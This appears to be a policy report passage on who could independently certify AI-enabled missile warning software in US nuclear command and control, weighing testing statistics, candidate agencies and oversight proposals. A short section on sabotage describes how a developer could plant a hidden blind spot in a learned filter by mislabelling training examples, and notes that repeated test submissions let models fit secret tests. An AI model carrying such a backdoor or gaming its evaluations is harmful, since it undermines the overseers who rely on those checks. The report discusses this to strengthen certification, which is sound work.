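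These overseers also deal with a different kind of failure. A pipe corrodes regardless of what an inspector checks, but an enemy might try to learn how warning software works and design an attack around it. A certifier of combat aircraft can leave part of this problem to commanders, judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly while they decide whether to risk enemy fire. A certifier of warning software couldn't divide the problem this way, because the software's main job is to detect an attack by someone trying to hide it.

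A peacetime record also proves less about nuclear command and control software than about naval reactors. Reactors do much the same work in peace as in war, so thousands of years of reactor operation without an accident are real evidence of safety. Years of operating a missile warning system can show how often it raises false alarms, but very little about how often it would miss a real attack, or what it would report after the first explosions had damaged some of the sensors.

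Operators can usually stop the activities these bodies oversee, but missile warning has to keep running. Stopping a machine is less safe when people depend on it, as the crew of the submarine USS Thresher did in April 1963. Navy investigators thought a leak had probably damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The shutdown would have protected the reactor, but it left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface, and all 129 people aboard died.

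## Who could credibly certify AI-enabled missile warning?

No existing body has everything needed to certify AI-enabled missile warning. Those that can refuse approval seem to have little expertise in machine learning, and those with the expertise either have no authority or help to build the systems. Even an ideal certifier would struggle, because the failures that matter most happen too rarely for anyone to measure their rate.

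### What the certifier would have to show

A missile warning system might use a learned filter to decide which infrared signals to pass on as possible missiles. The certifier would need evidence that the filter rarely raises false alarms and rarely misses real attacks. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, since a filter that passes fainter signals catches more missiles but also more sunlit clouds. The certifier would have to consider damaged sensors, an enemy trying to fool the filter, and a saboteur among its developers. It would also need to compare the new filter with the old one, which would stay in use if the new one failed certification.

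Before anyone can certify an AI-enabled missile warning system, someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable. The published requirement for "unambiguous" warning does not include a number. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Hays quotes, Congress stated that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It gave as examples the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision, but did not include missile warning.

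The choice is also partly political. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike can push states to automate further. A certifier can measure how often a filter raises false alarms and how often it misses real attacks, but elected leaders should decide how much risk of accidental war to accept for a better chance of detecting a surprise attack.

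### How long a clean record would have to be

Suppose serious false alarms occur randomly at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* years without a serious false alarm, a certifier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*T*.

| Time without a serious false alarm | Highest rate still plausible, with 95% confidence |
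|---|---|
| 95 days | About 11.5 a year |
| 3 years | One a year |
| 30 years | One in ten years |
| 3,000 years | One in a thousand years |

The first row is the combined length of the two trials of the first geosynchronous SBIRS satellite. If one false alarm occurred during the 30 years, the certifier would need about 47 years in all to show a rate below one per decade.

These figures hold only if the software and its surroundings stay the same. If the developer retrains a filter every six months, no version runs for more than half a year, and half a year without a false alarm can't rule out a rate of six a year. The certifier could count some of the old version's record toward the new one, but only if it had grounds to think the two behave alike.

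Engineers have known for decades that testing can't confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean waiting about 114 years. A certifier of missile-warning software couldn't shorten the wait by adding copies, because identical copies of a filter fed the same satellite data would all make the same mistake.

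To assess software, the FAA relies mainly on evidence about how the developer wrote and checked it, and a certifier of missile warning would have to do something similar. Civil regulators don't try to prove by testing that software meets a numerical failure-rate target. The best-known target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it excludes software faults.

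### What could stand in for 3,000 years

Recorded data are the most obvious substitute, because a computer can replay them much faster than they arrived, but there are too few of them. Suppose the filter receives one puzzling event a day. Showing a rate below one false alarm in a thousand years would take about 1.1 million such events without a mistake, which is about 3,000 years of recordings. At a tenth of a second per event, a computer could replay them all in about 30 hours.

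Nobody has recorded a large missile attack. Simulations can fill that gap, but only as well as their developers understand rockets, clouds and enemy decoys. Su and colleagues report a common concern that history offers too few nuclear crises to train AI on. That is a serious problem for a program that advises a president, but less so for a launch detector, which can learn from test flights, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars. If the filter detected 300 real launches in a row, a certifier could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of launches like those 300, though a mass attack with decoys might look quite different.

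A large number of recordings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a satellite may take hundreds of images of one rocket, and a filter that gets the first right will probably get the others right too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this kind of problem by calculating the least confidence an assessor should have after a series of tests that may be related. The method still requires test inputs that resemble those in real use, and nobody knows what the inputs would look like in a nuclear attack.

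Evidence about how engineers built the software can make up for some of the missing years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes a theory that combines an assessor's confidence that a program is fault-free with its record of failure-free operation. Suppose a certifier is 90% sure that a program contains nothing that could cause a false alarm, and the program then runs for ten years without one. The chance of another ten years without a false alarm is at least 97% if conditions stay the same, however often a faulty version would raise them. Without that initial confidence, the certifier couldn't rule out a rate of 0.3 false alarms a year, which would give only a 5% chance of another ten years without one.

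Nobody could honestly claim 90% confidence that a large learned model has no faults. A network that sorts noisy images will get some wrong, so the certifier would have to check whether the rest of the system would catch the mistakes.

The usual safeguard against a false warning is to require two kinds of sensor to agree. If the infrared satellites and the radars each raised one false alarm a year at random, and each alarm lasted ten minutes, alarms from the two would overlap about once in 26,000 years. The Space Force would need only three years without a false alarm from either system to show that each has a rate of at most one a year. But those rates would prove a very low combined risk only if the two systems fail independently. If one in a hundred of the infrared system's false alarms had a cause that also fooled the radars, both would report a false attack about once a century.

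Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to systems that compare the results of several separately written programs. Experiments can't establish that such programs fail independently at the very low rates required. Satellites and radars are more plausibly independent because satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves. However, the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 appeared on the displays when the sensors had detected nothing, because the errors arose later in the warning chain. Two learned filters could also share a weakness if developers trained them on the same simulator.

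The U.S. Air Force already applies this reasoning to navigation on nuclear-armed aircraft and missiles. If a weapon system combines two navigation sources that work on different principles, such as radar and inertial sensors, the sources themselves might not need independent software checks. The program that combines them will most likely need the strictest check, Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). By the same logic, a certifier of missile warning should examine most closely the software that merges satellite and radar data.

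A certifier can be too strict as well as too lenient. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions. Suppose an old filter has run for 20 years without a serious false alarm and its replacement for one. The upper limits on their false-alarm rates are 0.15 and 3 a year, so the new filter looks 20 times worse even if the two are equally good. A certifier that compared only these limits would keep the old filter in use indefinitely. Winkler and his colleagues recommend using all the available evidence, which here would include tests of both filters on the same recordings.

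The certifier would probably have to get most of that evidence from organisations it ought to be independent of. The Space Force operates the satellites that make the recordings, contractors build many of the simulators, and intelligence agencies know most about foreign missiles. GAO has recommended that military testing policy involve testers earlier and make more use of digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real systems. A digital twin would help a certifier only if the certifier could check the model.

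A certifier would also need test data that the developer had never seen. If a developer can submit a model, see its score and try again, the model will gradually fit the test without getting better at detecting missiles. The certifier would have to keep some recordings secret and replace them as developers became familiar with them.

### Why learned models strain the Air Force's checks

The Air Force's manual on nuclear weapon software probably doesn't cover missile warning, but it would be a natural starting point for a certifier. Under the manual, verifiers examine a program's source code, all of which should be "intelligible and easily audited", even if another program generated it. They may also use models and design documents, but may not judge the software on those alone.

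The source code that runs a neural network might pass this test easily, because most of it is multiplication and addition that an engineer could read in an afternoon. But the engineer would learn almost nothing about which signals the filter discards, because this depends on perhaps millions of weights that the developer's computers adjusted during training. The U.S. Air Force counts parameters and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so a developer couldn't easily argue that the weights fall outside the review. Even so, the verifier would have no practical way to interpret them.

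Using AI would hinder the search for sabotage most. In ordinary code, a verifier might find an unexplained instruction to ignore launches from a certain place. A saboteur could produce the same behaviour in a learned filter by mislabelling some of its training examples, and no line of code would show it. Su and colleagues list corrupted training data among the concerns governments have raised, and add that because AI systems are opaque, the resulting errors could lead to dangerous decisions. The verifier would have to examine where the training data came from and who could have changed them.

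The Air Force also wants verifiers to rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the delivered copy. For a learned model, that would mean training it again. Training often involves random starting values and calculations that run in a slightly different order each time, so a second run may produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with the model. Developers can prevent much of this variation if they plan for it, so a certifier would have to set its rules before training began, when most programme teams would not yet be thinking about approval.

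Some of the manual's other rules are easier to apply, such as its ban on software that can modify its own instructions. A model whose weights are fixed would comply. A model that kept learning on duty would, strictly speaking, change its weights and not its instructions, but it would still defeat the rule's purpose, which is to keep the certified version in use.

Frequent retraining conflicts with a different rule. Many software companies use continuous delivery, in which an update goes into service as soon as it passes the developer's automated tests. The U.S. Air Force bars this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent verifier. It permits continuous delivery for less critical software in the same weapon system if several safeguards are in place:

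- The critical software takes no input from the frequently updated software.
- Data flow only one way, from the critical software outwards.
- Automated tests of the connections between the two run with every release.
- The independent verifier reviews the design and the release process.

The Safety Center can still order a full check after many small updates.

This arrangement would suit a program that draws maps for a warning crew, since it only receives data, but not a learned filter at the start of the chain, since every later step depends on its output. A certifier that applied the Air Force's rule to missile warning would have to approve every retrained version of the filter before use.

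The Pentagon is trying to speed up software development generally. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. AI that helps engineers write ordinary code is a smaller problem for a certifier than AI that detects missiles, because a verifier can still read the code. The Air Force's requirement that generated code be intelligible would apply to this code. But if developers produce code much faster, independent verifiers will either need more staff or hold up more releases.

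Better tools for examining neural networks may eventually help. But *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) argues that no technique can make large, complex models understandable without some loss of performance. Saltini considers current deep-learning models unfit for high-stakes nuclear uses, partly because people under time pressure can't check how a model reached its output. Her main examples are large language models, though, and a filter with one narrow task could be far smaller and easier to test. She sees more benefit from AI in narrow functions with backups and human oversight.

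Engineers could add a simple rule that the filter may never discard a signal above a certain brightness. A verifier could read that rule and test it thoroughly. The rule would limit the damage if the model failed on an obvious launch, but it would not help with the faint signals that were the reason for using a learned model.

### How the candidates compare

STRATCOM currently certifies warning sensors, but it also uses them, so it is not an independent certifier. It may also lack the skills to certify AI-enabled warning. According to Hays, its commander told Congress in 2025 that the command "requires data scientists with expertise in AI".

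In the table, a dagger (†) marks a judgement inferred from a body's role or general reputation. The other entries are based on laws, official rules or published investigations.

| Candidate | Access to secret data | Skill in machine learning | Distance from developer and user | Power to refuse | Capacity to re-approve updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Safety Center | Good for weapons, uncertain for sensors† | Probably limited† | Outside the programme offices, inside the Air Force | Yes, for nuclear weapon software | Thorough but probably slow† |
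| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Legal right to test records | Has AI guidance, but too few experts for some programmes | Outside the services, under the Secretary | Over test plans only | Weak since the 2025 cuts |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Good for weapons, partial for sensors† | Strong† | Outside the Department, but they make some warning sensors† | None over warning† | Good if someone pays† |
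| National Security Agency | Very good† | Strong† | Inside the Department | Over its own codes and keys | Moderate† |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Good† | Strong in general†, but with few staff for responsible AI | Inside the Department and responsible for speeding up AI | None over warning† | Weak |
| Federally funded research centres | Good† | Strong at some† | Varies, since some help to engineer the systems† | None† | Good if someone pays† |
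| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Limited† | Strong† | Good† | None† | Limited† |
| GAO | Legal right to most records | Limited† | Very good | None | Poor† |
| Staff lent by the FAA or NRC | Would need new clearances† | Strong on safety evidence, still developing for AI | Good† | None while on loan† | Too few people† |

The Air Force Safety Center is the only candidate that already withholds approval from military nuclear software as part of its normal work. It would be slightly more independent of the developer than it is with bombers, because the Space Force, which buys the main warning satellites, is a separate service within the same department. But the Center is more used to guarding against unauthorised launches than failed ones, and with missile warning it would have to take missed attacks as seriously as false alarms. It would also need to hire machine learning specialists,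 who can earn far more elsewhere.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already knows the warning systems and their testers. But his office has lost much of its staff, and Military Times reports that by May 2026 it had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its work. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider two changes that would help. One would explicitly put programmes on the fast acquisition route under the office's authority. The other would give the office its own store of test data, which would make it less dependent on what the services choose to show it. Neither change would let the office stop the Space Force from using a new filter.

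Staffing and planning problems at the Chief Digital and AI Office are a reason not to have it certify AI-enabled missile warning, though it might seem the natural home for expertise in military AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (*Military Times*, 2026) describes these problems, drawing on a GAO report from October. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring that placed the office under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief.

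Even with more staff, the office would have a conflict of interest because its goal is to accelerate AI across the Department. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it promoted the reactors it licensed. The office has also become harder to follow from outside. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has renamed it the SIO and that experts want it to publish as much as it did under its old name.

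The National Security Agency may be better than the other candidates at finding sabotage. It has long experience of hiding information and uncovering what others have hidden, and its staff routinely handle intelligence that few other agencies may see. But it answers to the Secretary of Defense, and it collects some of the intelligence that military commanders use to judge an attack. It would therefore be better suited to advising on sabotage and deception than to making the final decision on certification.

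The nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the Department of Energy. They have cleared scientists, very powerful computers and long practice in judging weapons that they can't fully test. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, they have combined simulations, component tests and old data to decide whether a warhead would still work. A certifier of missile warning would also have to judge a system it couldn't fully test, but that system, unlike a warhead, must cope with an enemy who keeps changing his methods. Los Alamos and Sandia make the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions and contribute to attack warning, so neither should judge software that relies on those sensors. Livermore would have less of a conflict of interest.

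Federally funded research centres are private non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government. They handle classified data and are expected under federal rules to avoid conflicts of interest. Some are much more involved in warning programmes than others. The Aerospace Corporation helps the Space Force engineer and buy satellites, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory develops sensors and detection methods for missile defence. The Institute for Defense Analyses would be a more independent choice because it builds no such systems and has long analysed tests for the operational test director.

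The institute's funding is less secure. After Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an end to the test office's contractor support in 2025, CBS News reported that the institute had not yet dismissed anyone but was still working out how the order would affect its staff. A research centre that finds serious faults in a favoured system can lose its next contract without anyone publicly deciding to silence it. A longer contract, paid for by someone other than the programme office, would reduce that risk.

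The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so it has no role in building or using warning systems. It mainly tests commercial AI models and develops voluntary standards. Its staff know how to look for hidden behaviour in a model, but they have much less reason to know how a rocket's exhaust looks through cloud. The Center could help design the tests, but it would need access to sensor data, and Congress would have to give it legal authority before it could refuse to certify a system.

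GAO is the most independent candidate and has an unusually long record on missile warning, but Congress probably couldn't make it the certifier. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove him. Deciding whether the military may use a system would very likely count as an executive power. GAO could still check whether another certifier was doing its job.

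The FAA and the NRC could lend engineers. The U.S. Air Force manual cites both agencies' use of independent checking to justify its own. NRC staff who spent three years questioning the design at Limerick would be useful in any dispute about whether two sensors fail independently. The engineers could not bring their agencies' legal powers, however, and neither agency has an established method for approving a learned model in a function where failure would be catastrophic. The loan would also come at a bad time, since both agencies are under pressure to approve civil projects faster.

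Updates could overwhelm any of these bodies. If NC3 eventually contained 20 learned components and developers retrained each one twice a year, a certifier would face 40 decisions a year. For comparison, the operational test director's office produced 28 reports on individual systems across the whole military in fiscal 2025. A certifier could review small changes more lightly, but with a learned model it may have to repeat most of the tests to find out whether a change is small.

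The most credible arrangement among existing organisations would probably have the Air Force Safety Center make the certification decision and Livermore or the Institute for Defense Analyses do the technical work, with help from the National Security Agency on the risk of sabotage. This would be better than having the software's user certify it. But the veto would still belong to an Air Force office whose leaders the Air Force appoints, and someone would have to extend that veto to missile warning.

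### Could civil AI auditors help?

Outside the military, AI auditing gained some official backing in 2026. Illinois adopted an audit law, and California adopted a registry of AI auditors. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor.

None of these gives anyone authority over missile warning. States can't regulate how the federal government runs its nuclear forces, and the accord isn't legally binding even on the companies that signed it. An audit of a commercial developer might matter indirectly if that company supplied a model to the military, since it could show, for example, whether the company protects its training data from tampering. But a defence contractor is more likely to train a missile filter on satellite recordings than to adapt a commercial chatbot, so the audit might not cover the model used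 for missile warning.

AI auditors' expertise is more useful here than their authority. Auditors who can design secret test sets, look for hidden behaviour and question a developer's claims could do some of the same work on a missile-warning filter once they have security clearances. A registry might help the government find them, but it would need to check their independence as well as their qualifications, because an auditor that earns most of its income from AI companies may hesitate to fail a client's model.

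These auditors would still have much to learn about missile warning. When a commercial model is faulty, the company can usually withdraw it, and auditors can learn from customers' complaints. Missile warning crews may have no chance to correct an error, and auditors can't study the most serious failures because they have never happened. Few people are likely to have experience with both machine learning and warning sensors, and many of those who do probably work for the contractors and laboratories that build the systems.

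## What oversight models have been proposed, and what would each change?

Most published proposals for overseeing AI in nuclear command and control would leave the final decision with the Department of Defense or the president. They differ more in who would examine the software and who would hear about its faults. The table starts with the proposals that would move the least authority out of the Department.

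| Proposal | Who would decide | On what evidence | Could they refuse a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI risk framework | The Department's AI office and STRATCOM | Tests of the model, its operators and its security | Unclear |
| Legal ban on AI in nuclear launch | Congress would set the limit and the Department would apply it | No particular tests | Only for the banned use |
| Numerical limit on accidental launch | Governments would agree the limit, and each would probably check itself | Estimates of how often each safeguard fails | Yes, but each government would be refusing its own system |
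| Periodic "failsafe" review | The Secretary of Defense, on the reviewers' advice | Classified information about weapons, communications and warning | The reviewers could not |
| Stronger congressional oversight | Congress, mainly through the budget | Hearings, briefings and outside advice | Yes, by withholding money |

None of the five would create a permanent outside body that had to approve missile warning software before the military could use it.

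### Frameworks inside the Department

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes common guidance for assessing AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. Four of the five bodies that would write the guidance belong to the Department of Defense: STRATCOM, the policy office, the nuclear deterrence office, and DARPA. The fifth, the NNSA, belongs to the Energy Department. STRATCOM and the Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply the guidance to particular systems.

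The memo is most useful on what to test. Assessors would measure how often a model presents false information with confidence, using data like what it would process in service. They would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on both the model and its operators. Tests with tired operators could reveal a danger that tests of the software alone would miss. For example, if crews stop checking a new filter's output because it raises fewer false alarms than the old one, they might accept a false alarm that they would have rejected before.

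Other parts of the memo suit missile warning less well. It discusses the risk of generative AI inventing facts, which is a different failure from a filter discarding a real launch. It doesn't discuss how many launches a filter could acceptably miss, or specify what would happen to a system that performed badly. The results would inform the Nuclear Weapons Council, which could presumably decline to endorse a system, but the plan gives nobody a specific power to stop one.

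STRATCOM would help write and apply the guidance, then rely on the system it had assessed. The AI office would offer a second opinion, but it exists partly to speed up the Department's use of AI and has struggled to fill its responsible AI posts. The framework might still improve on current practice by requiring STRATCOM to answer a standard set of questions. Participants in the federation's 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance for assessing AI in NC3.

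The federation also wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council. In *Senate Armed Services Committee Testimony*, Haney (2015), then the commander of STRATCOM, described the council as a joint body through which the defence and energy departments coordinate, reach consensus and set priorities. Witnesses listed for the U.S. Senate's hearing on the council's work, *The Nuclear Weapons Council* (2022), include the head of the NNSA, the commander of STRATCOM, and the Pentagon's chiefs of acquisition and research. These officials make, buy and use nuclear systems, so the council is poorly placed to act as an independent certifier.

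AI specialists could still help the council, which endorses military requirements, because they might point out that a requirement is untestable before anyone spends money on meeting it. The change could also be quick. According to the federation, the council can create subcommittees without new legislation, and the specialists could attend one of those instead of becoming full members.

But the council deals mainly with weapons and the aircraft and missiles that deliver them. A 2017 law reproduced in the U.S. Code refers to a different internal body, the Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System. If that second council is still active, AI specialists might be more useful there, because it deals with the communications that leaders depend on.

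Congress already requires the Department to assess some of these systems itself. Under a provision in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 24*, officials must assess the nuclear systems they are responsible for once every two years. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires the commanders of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to judge each year whether nuclear command and control could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another enemy. Cyber Command knows how attackers work and doesn't depend on missile warning as STRATCOM does, so it can add some of the independence that a self-assessment lacks. But the two commanders must make the assessment jointly, and both answer to the Secretary of Defense.

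### Laws about human control

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human control over carrying out a launch order. But this statement of policy doesn't appoint a tester, set a standard or prevent the Department from using a system that no outsider has examined.

A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would set a firmer rule by prohibiting the Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act*. It would also prohibit AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. The summary calls for safeguards on the development, testing, fielding and later monitoring of military AI, but none of the three prohibitions it lists requires independent testing.

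A ban on launch by AI would do little about a false warning. Suppose a machine-learning filter mistakes sunlight on clouds for 200 missiles, the crew believes it, and the president orders a strike. Humans would have made and carried out the decision, so no one would have broken the ban. In discussing section 1638, the federation's memo similarly argues that AI creates problems that keeping a human in the loop does not solve.

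The ban would still have some value because it would be harder for a future administration to abandon than a general's promise. It would also be fairly easy to check, because an inspector could trace the path of a launch order to see whether it can continue without human action. The inspector would not need to understand how a neural network makes its decisions.

The ban's scope would depend on how AI is defined. Pre-programmed software already composes the launch message after a human has decided to launch, and some people count rule-based programs as AI. If AI were defined broadly, a ban on any use of it in a launch could prohibit software the military has used for years. According to Slotkin's summary, the ban is meant to keep the decision with the commander in chief, which suggests that she does not intend to outlaw that software.

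To require independent testing, Congress would have to write a more specific law. It could identify the warning software covered, specify who must test it and what data they must see, and forbid the software's use until the testers had reported. The law on the Pentagon's operational test director is a precedent, but it requires a report before full-rate production. For warning software, Congress would have to require the report before crews begin to rely on a new version.

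### A numerical limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments limit the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example to less than one in 10 million per year, and leave each other free to choose how to meet that limit. They think a promise of human control can create a false sense of security, because a human may trust a faulty system too much or have too little time to question it.

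The idea comes from civil nuclear regulation. Early American rules mostly required reactors to have specific safety features. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of various accidents by tracing each possible chain of failures. The NRC researched the method further after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 its benchmark for the most serious accidents was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

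A performance-based rule specifies a result. The NRC gives the example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. For missile warning, such a rule would let one country use a learned filter with several conventional checks and another use no AI at all, as long as both stayed under the limit.

Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree. They start with something going wrong, then estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

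| Event | Chance, given the events above it | Chance per year of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The filter produces a convincing false track | | 1 in 5 |
| Automatic checks fail to remove it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| The crew fails to reject it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25,000 |
| The president orders a launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 million |

This system would meet Saltini and Pan's example limit if a false track from the filter were the only source of risk. But engineers would have to add the risk from every other source, such as a faulty message or a hacked display. Three equally dangerous sources would give a combined risk of about one in 8 million a year, which exceeds the limit.

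The result also depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If crews relax because the computer has already checked the track, they might miss one false track in five instead of one in 50. The risk would rise tenfold, to one in 2.5 million.

The last row is the hardest to estimate. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record of how presidents respond to a convincing false warning. If the chance of ordering a launch were one in ten rather than one in 1,000, the annual risk would be one in 250,000. An assessor could therefore make the system pass or fail by changing this guess. The events are also too rare for any practical test to confirm the final figure.

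Saltini and Pan accept that these methods are weak on human behaviour and organisational culture, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Even one chance in 10 million might be too high, they say, given what a nuclear war would do. They would therefore keep several layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, as the NRC does. They still think trying to quantify the risk would be worthwhile, because failing to produce a credible figure would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

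The method is probably more useful for comparing two systems than for proving that either meets an absolute limit. If a new filter produces half as many convincing false tracks as the old one and nothing else changes, the risk from false tracks falls by half, whatever the chance that a president would act on one. Saltini and Pan suggest an overall goal that fits such comparisons: AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. Assessors would still have to check that nothing else had changed, since crews and leaders may respond differently to a warning from a system they consider more advanced.

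The proposed limit also covers only the "never" half of "always/never". A warning system that never reported anything would cause no accidental launches, so it would pass. Governments would need a second limit for missed attacks. They would also have to define "accidental" carefully, because a president who believes a false warning orders a launch deliberately. Saltini and Pan evidently intend to cover this case, since their example includes false threat data that leads to a recommendation to strike.

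Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on the risk limits first and then bring in other countries through existing diplomatic forums. They don't propose an independent regulator to check the calculations. In civil nuclear power, the NRC sets the benchmark and its staff question the company's estimates, as they did for years over one module at Limerick. A defence ministry that calculated its own risk could choose favourable assumptions, and other governments would have little way to find out. Saltini and Pan point out that promises of human control are hard to verify, but a secret probability would be at least as hard to verify.

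### The failsafe reviews

Of the five models, the failsafe review is the only one the United States has tried on the whole nuclear system, including missile warning. In 1958 the Air Force used "failsafe" for a procedure under which bombers heading for a target would not attack without a specific instruction to continue. According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), the term now covers any safeguard against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon.

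The first review, by the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction, ran from 1990 to 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair it. The committee had to assess whether the command system prevented unauthorised use and whether it would carry out a genuine order quickly and reliably. It therefore covered both parts of "always/never", unlike the Air Force's software certification.

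Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. He writes that it "authorized" them, but an advisory committee can only recommend. Berghofer identifies, with some confidence, one result of the committee's work, which is that the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s. Outsiders without a veto can therefore bring about an important change to nuclear equipment, though this one came years after the committee reported.

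Congress ordered another review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group co-chaired by the former senator Sam Nunn, had campaigned for it since 2020. Nunn had also pressed for the first review. According to the group's *Failsafe Review* (2022), the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review that the new review would examine nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that assesses attacks. The group wanted it to look for ways to prevent the mistaken use of a weapon after a false warning.

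The independence of the second group of reviewers is less clear. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet, the law required the Secretary of Defense to charter an independent federal advisory committee. Andreasen quotes looser wording, which required the Secretary to "provide for the conduct of an independent review" in a manner similar to the first committee's. A federal advisory committee normally has a public charter and public members, whereas the looser wording might let the Secretary hire a contractor or appoint a small private panel.

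Berghofer calls the reviewers in both cases "semi-independent third parties" who could see classified information but were not part of the nuclear enterprise. None of these accounts names the people or organisation that carried out the second review, so an outsider can't check whether its reviewers had worked on the systems they examined or hoped for more work from the Department.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed on it. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed. The Initiative is more likely to be right, because it worked with Congress on the law and states the briefing as a fact. Berghofer also reports that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review or what it would do with the findings. What the review found about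 missile warning software is not public.

Total secrecy isn't unusual for reports on this subject. In June 2025 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General listed its *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which concerns command after a nuclear attack, with a notice that no redacted version was available. The Department can sometimes release more. For example, a version of the final report from the first failsafe review is public.

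The fiscal 2022 legislation also produced a study of NC3. Defense Daily reported that a House subcommittee wanted the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review plans for the system through 2030. PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, an unofficial summary of the final law, describes a review by an independent research centre that the Pentagon would hire, with a final report due in March 2023. If the summary is accurate, Congress may have replaced a body that usually publishes its work with one that the Pentagon selects and pays.

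Reviews of this kind are too infrequent to keep up with software changes. The two failsafe reviews ended about 32 years apart. If a developer retrained a warning filter twice a year, it would produce about 64 versions in that time. Even with a review every five years, outsiders would see only one version in ten. Reviewers also have much more than software to cover. Andreasen's idea of failsafe includes a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, limits on the president's sole authority to order a launch, and devices to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch.

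It might be better to use these reviews to check the certifiers. Outsiders with security clearances could read STRATCOM's classified rules, choose several warning systems it had approved, and see whether the evidence had justified each decision. They could also ask whether STRATCOM had ever refused to approve a system. They would not have to approve every update, and they could publish a short judgement on the process without revealing how any sensor works.

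Andreasen wants the president to make the reviews regular. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* now calls for new reviews that consider AI in every country with nuclear weapons. Each country could conduct its own without a treaty or inspections by a rival, which makes the idea easier to adopt than Saltini and Pan's shared limit. But a government could appoint friendly reviewers and announce that they had found nothing serious.

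France permanently separates some of these responsibilities. Under its defence code, a system of government control keeps the chain responsible for the security of nuclear weapons separate from the chain that carries out the nuclear mission, and the government reports to Parliament on this system. French officials consider the arrangement specific to their own forces. Berghofer presents it mainly as evidence that a government can explain its safeguards without revealing secrets. The United States could similarly publish who certifies warning software and what kinds of evidence they need, while keeping sensor settings classified.

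### Closer oversight by Congress

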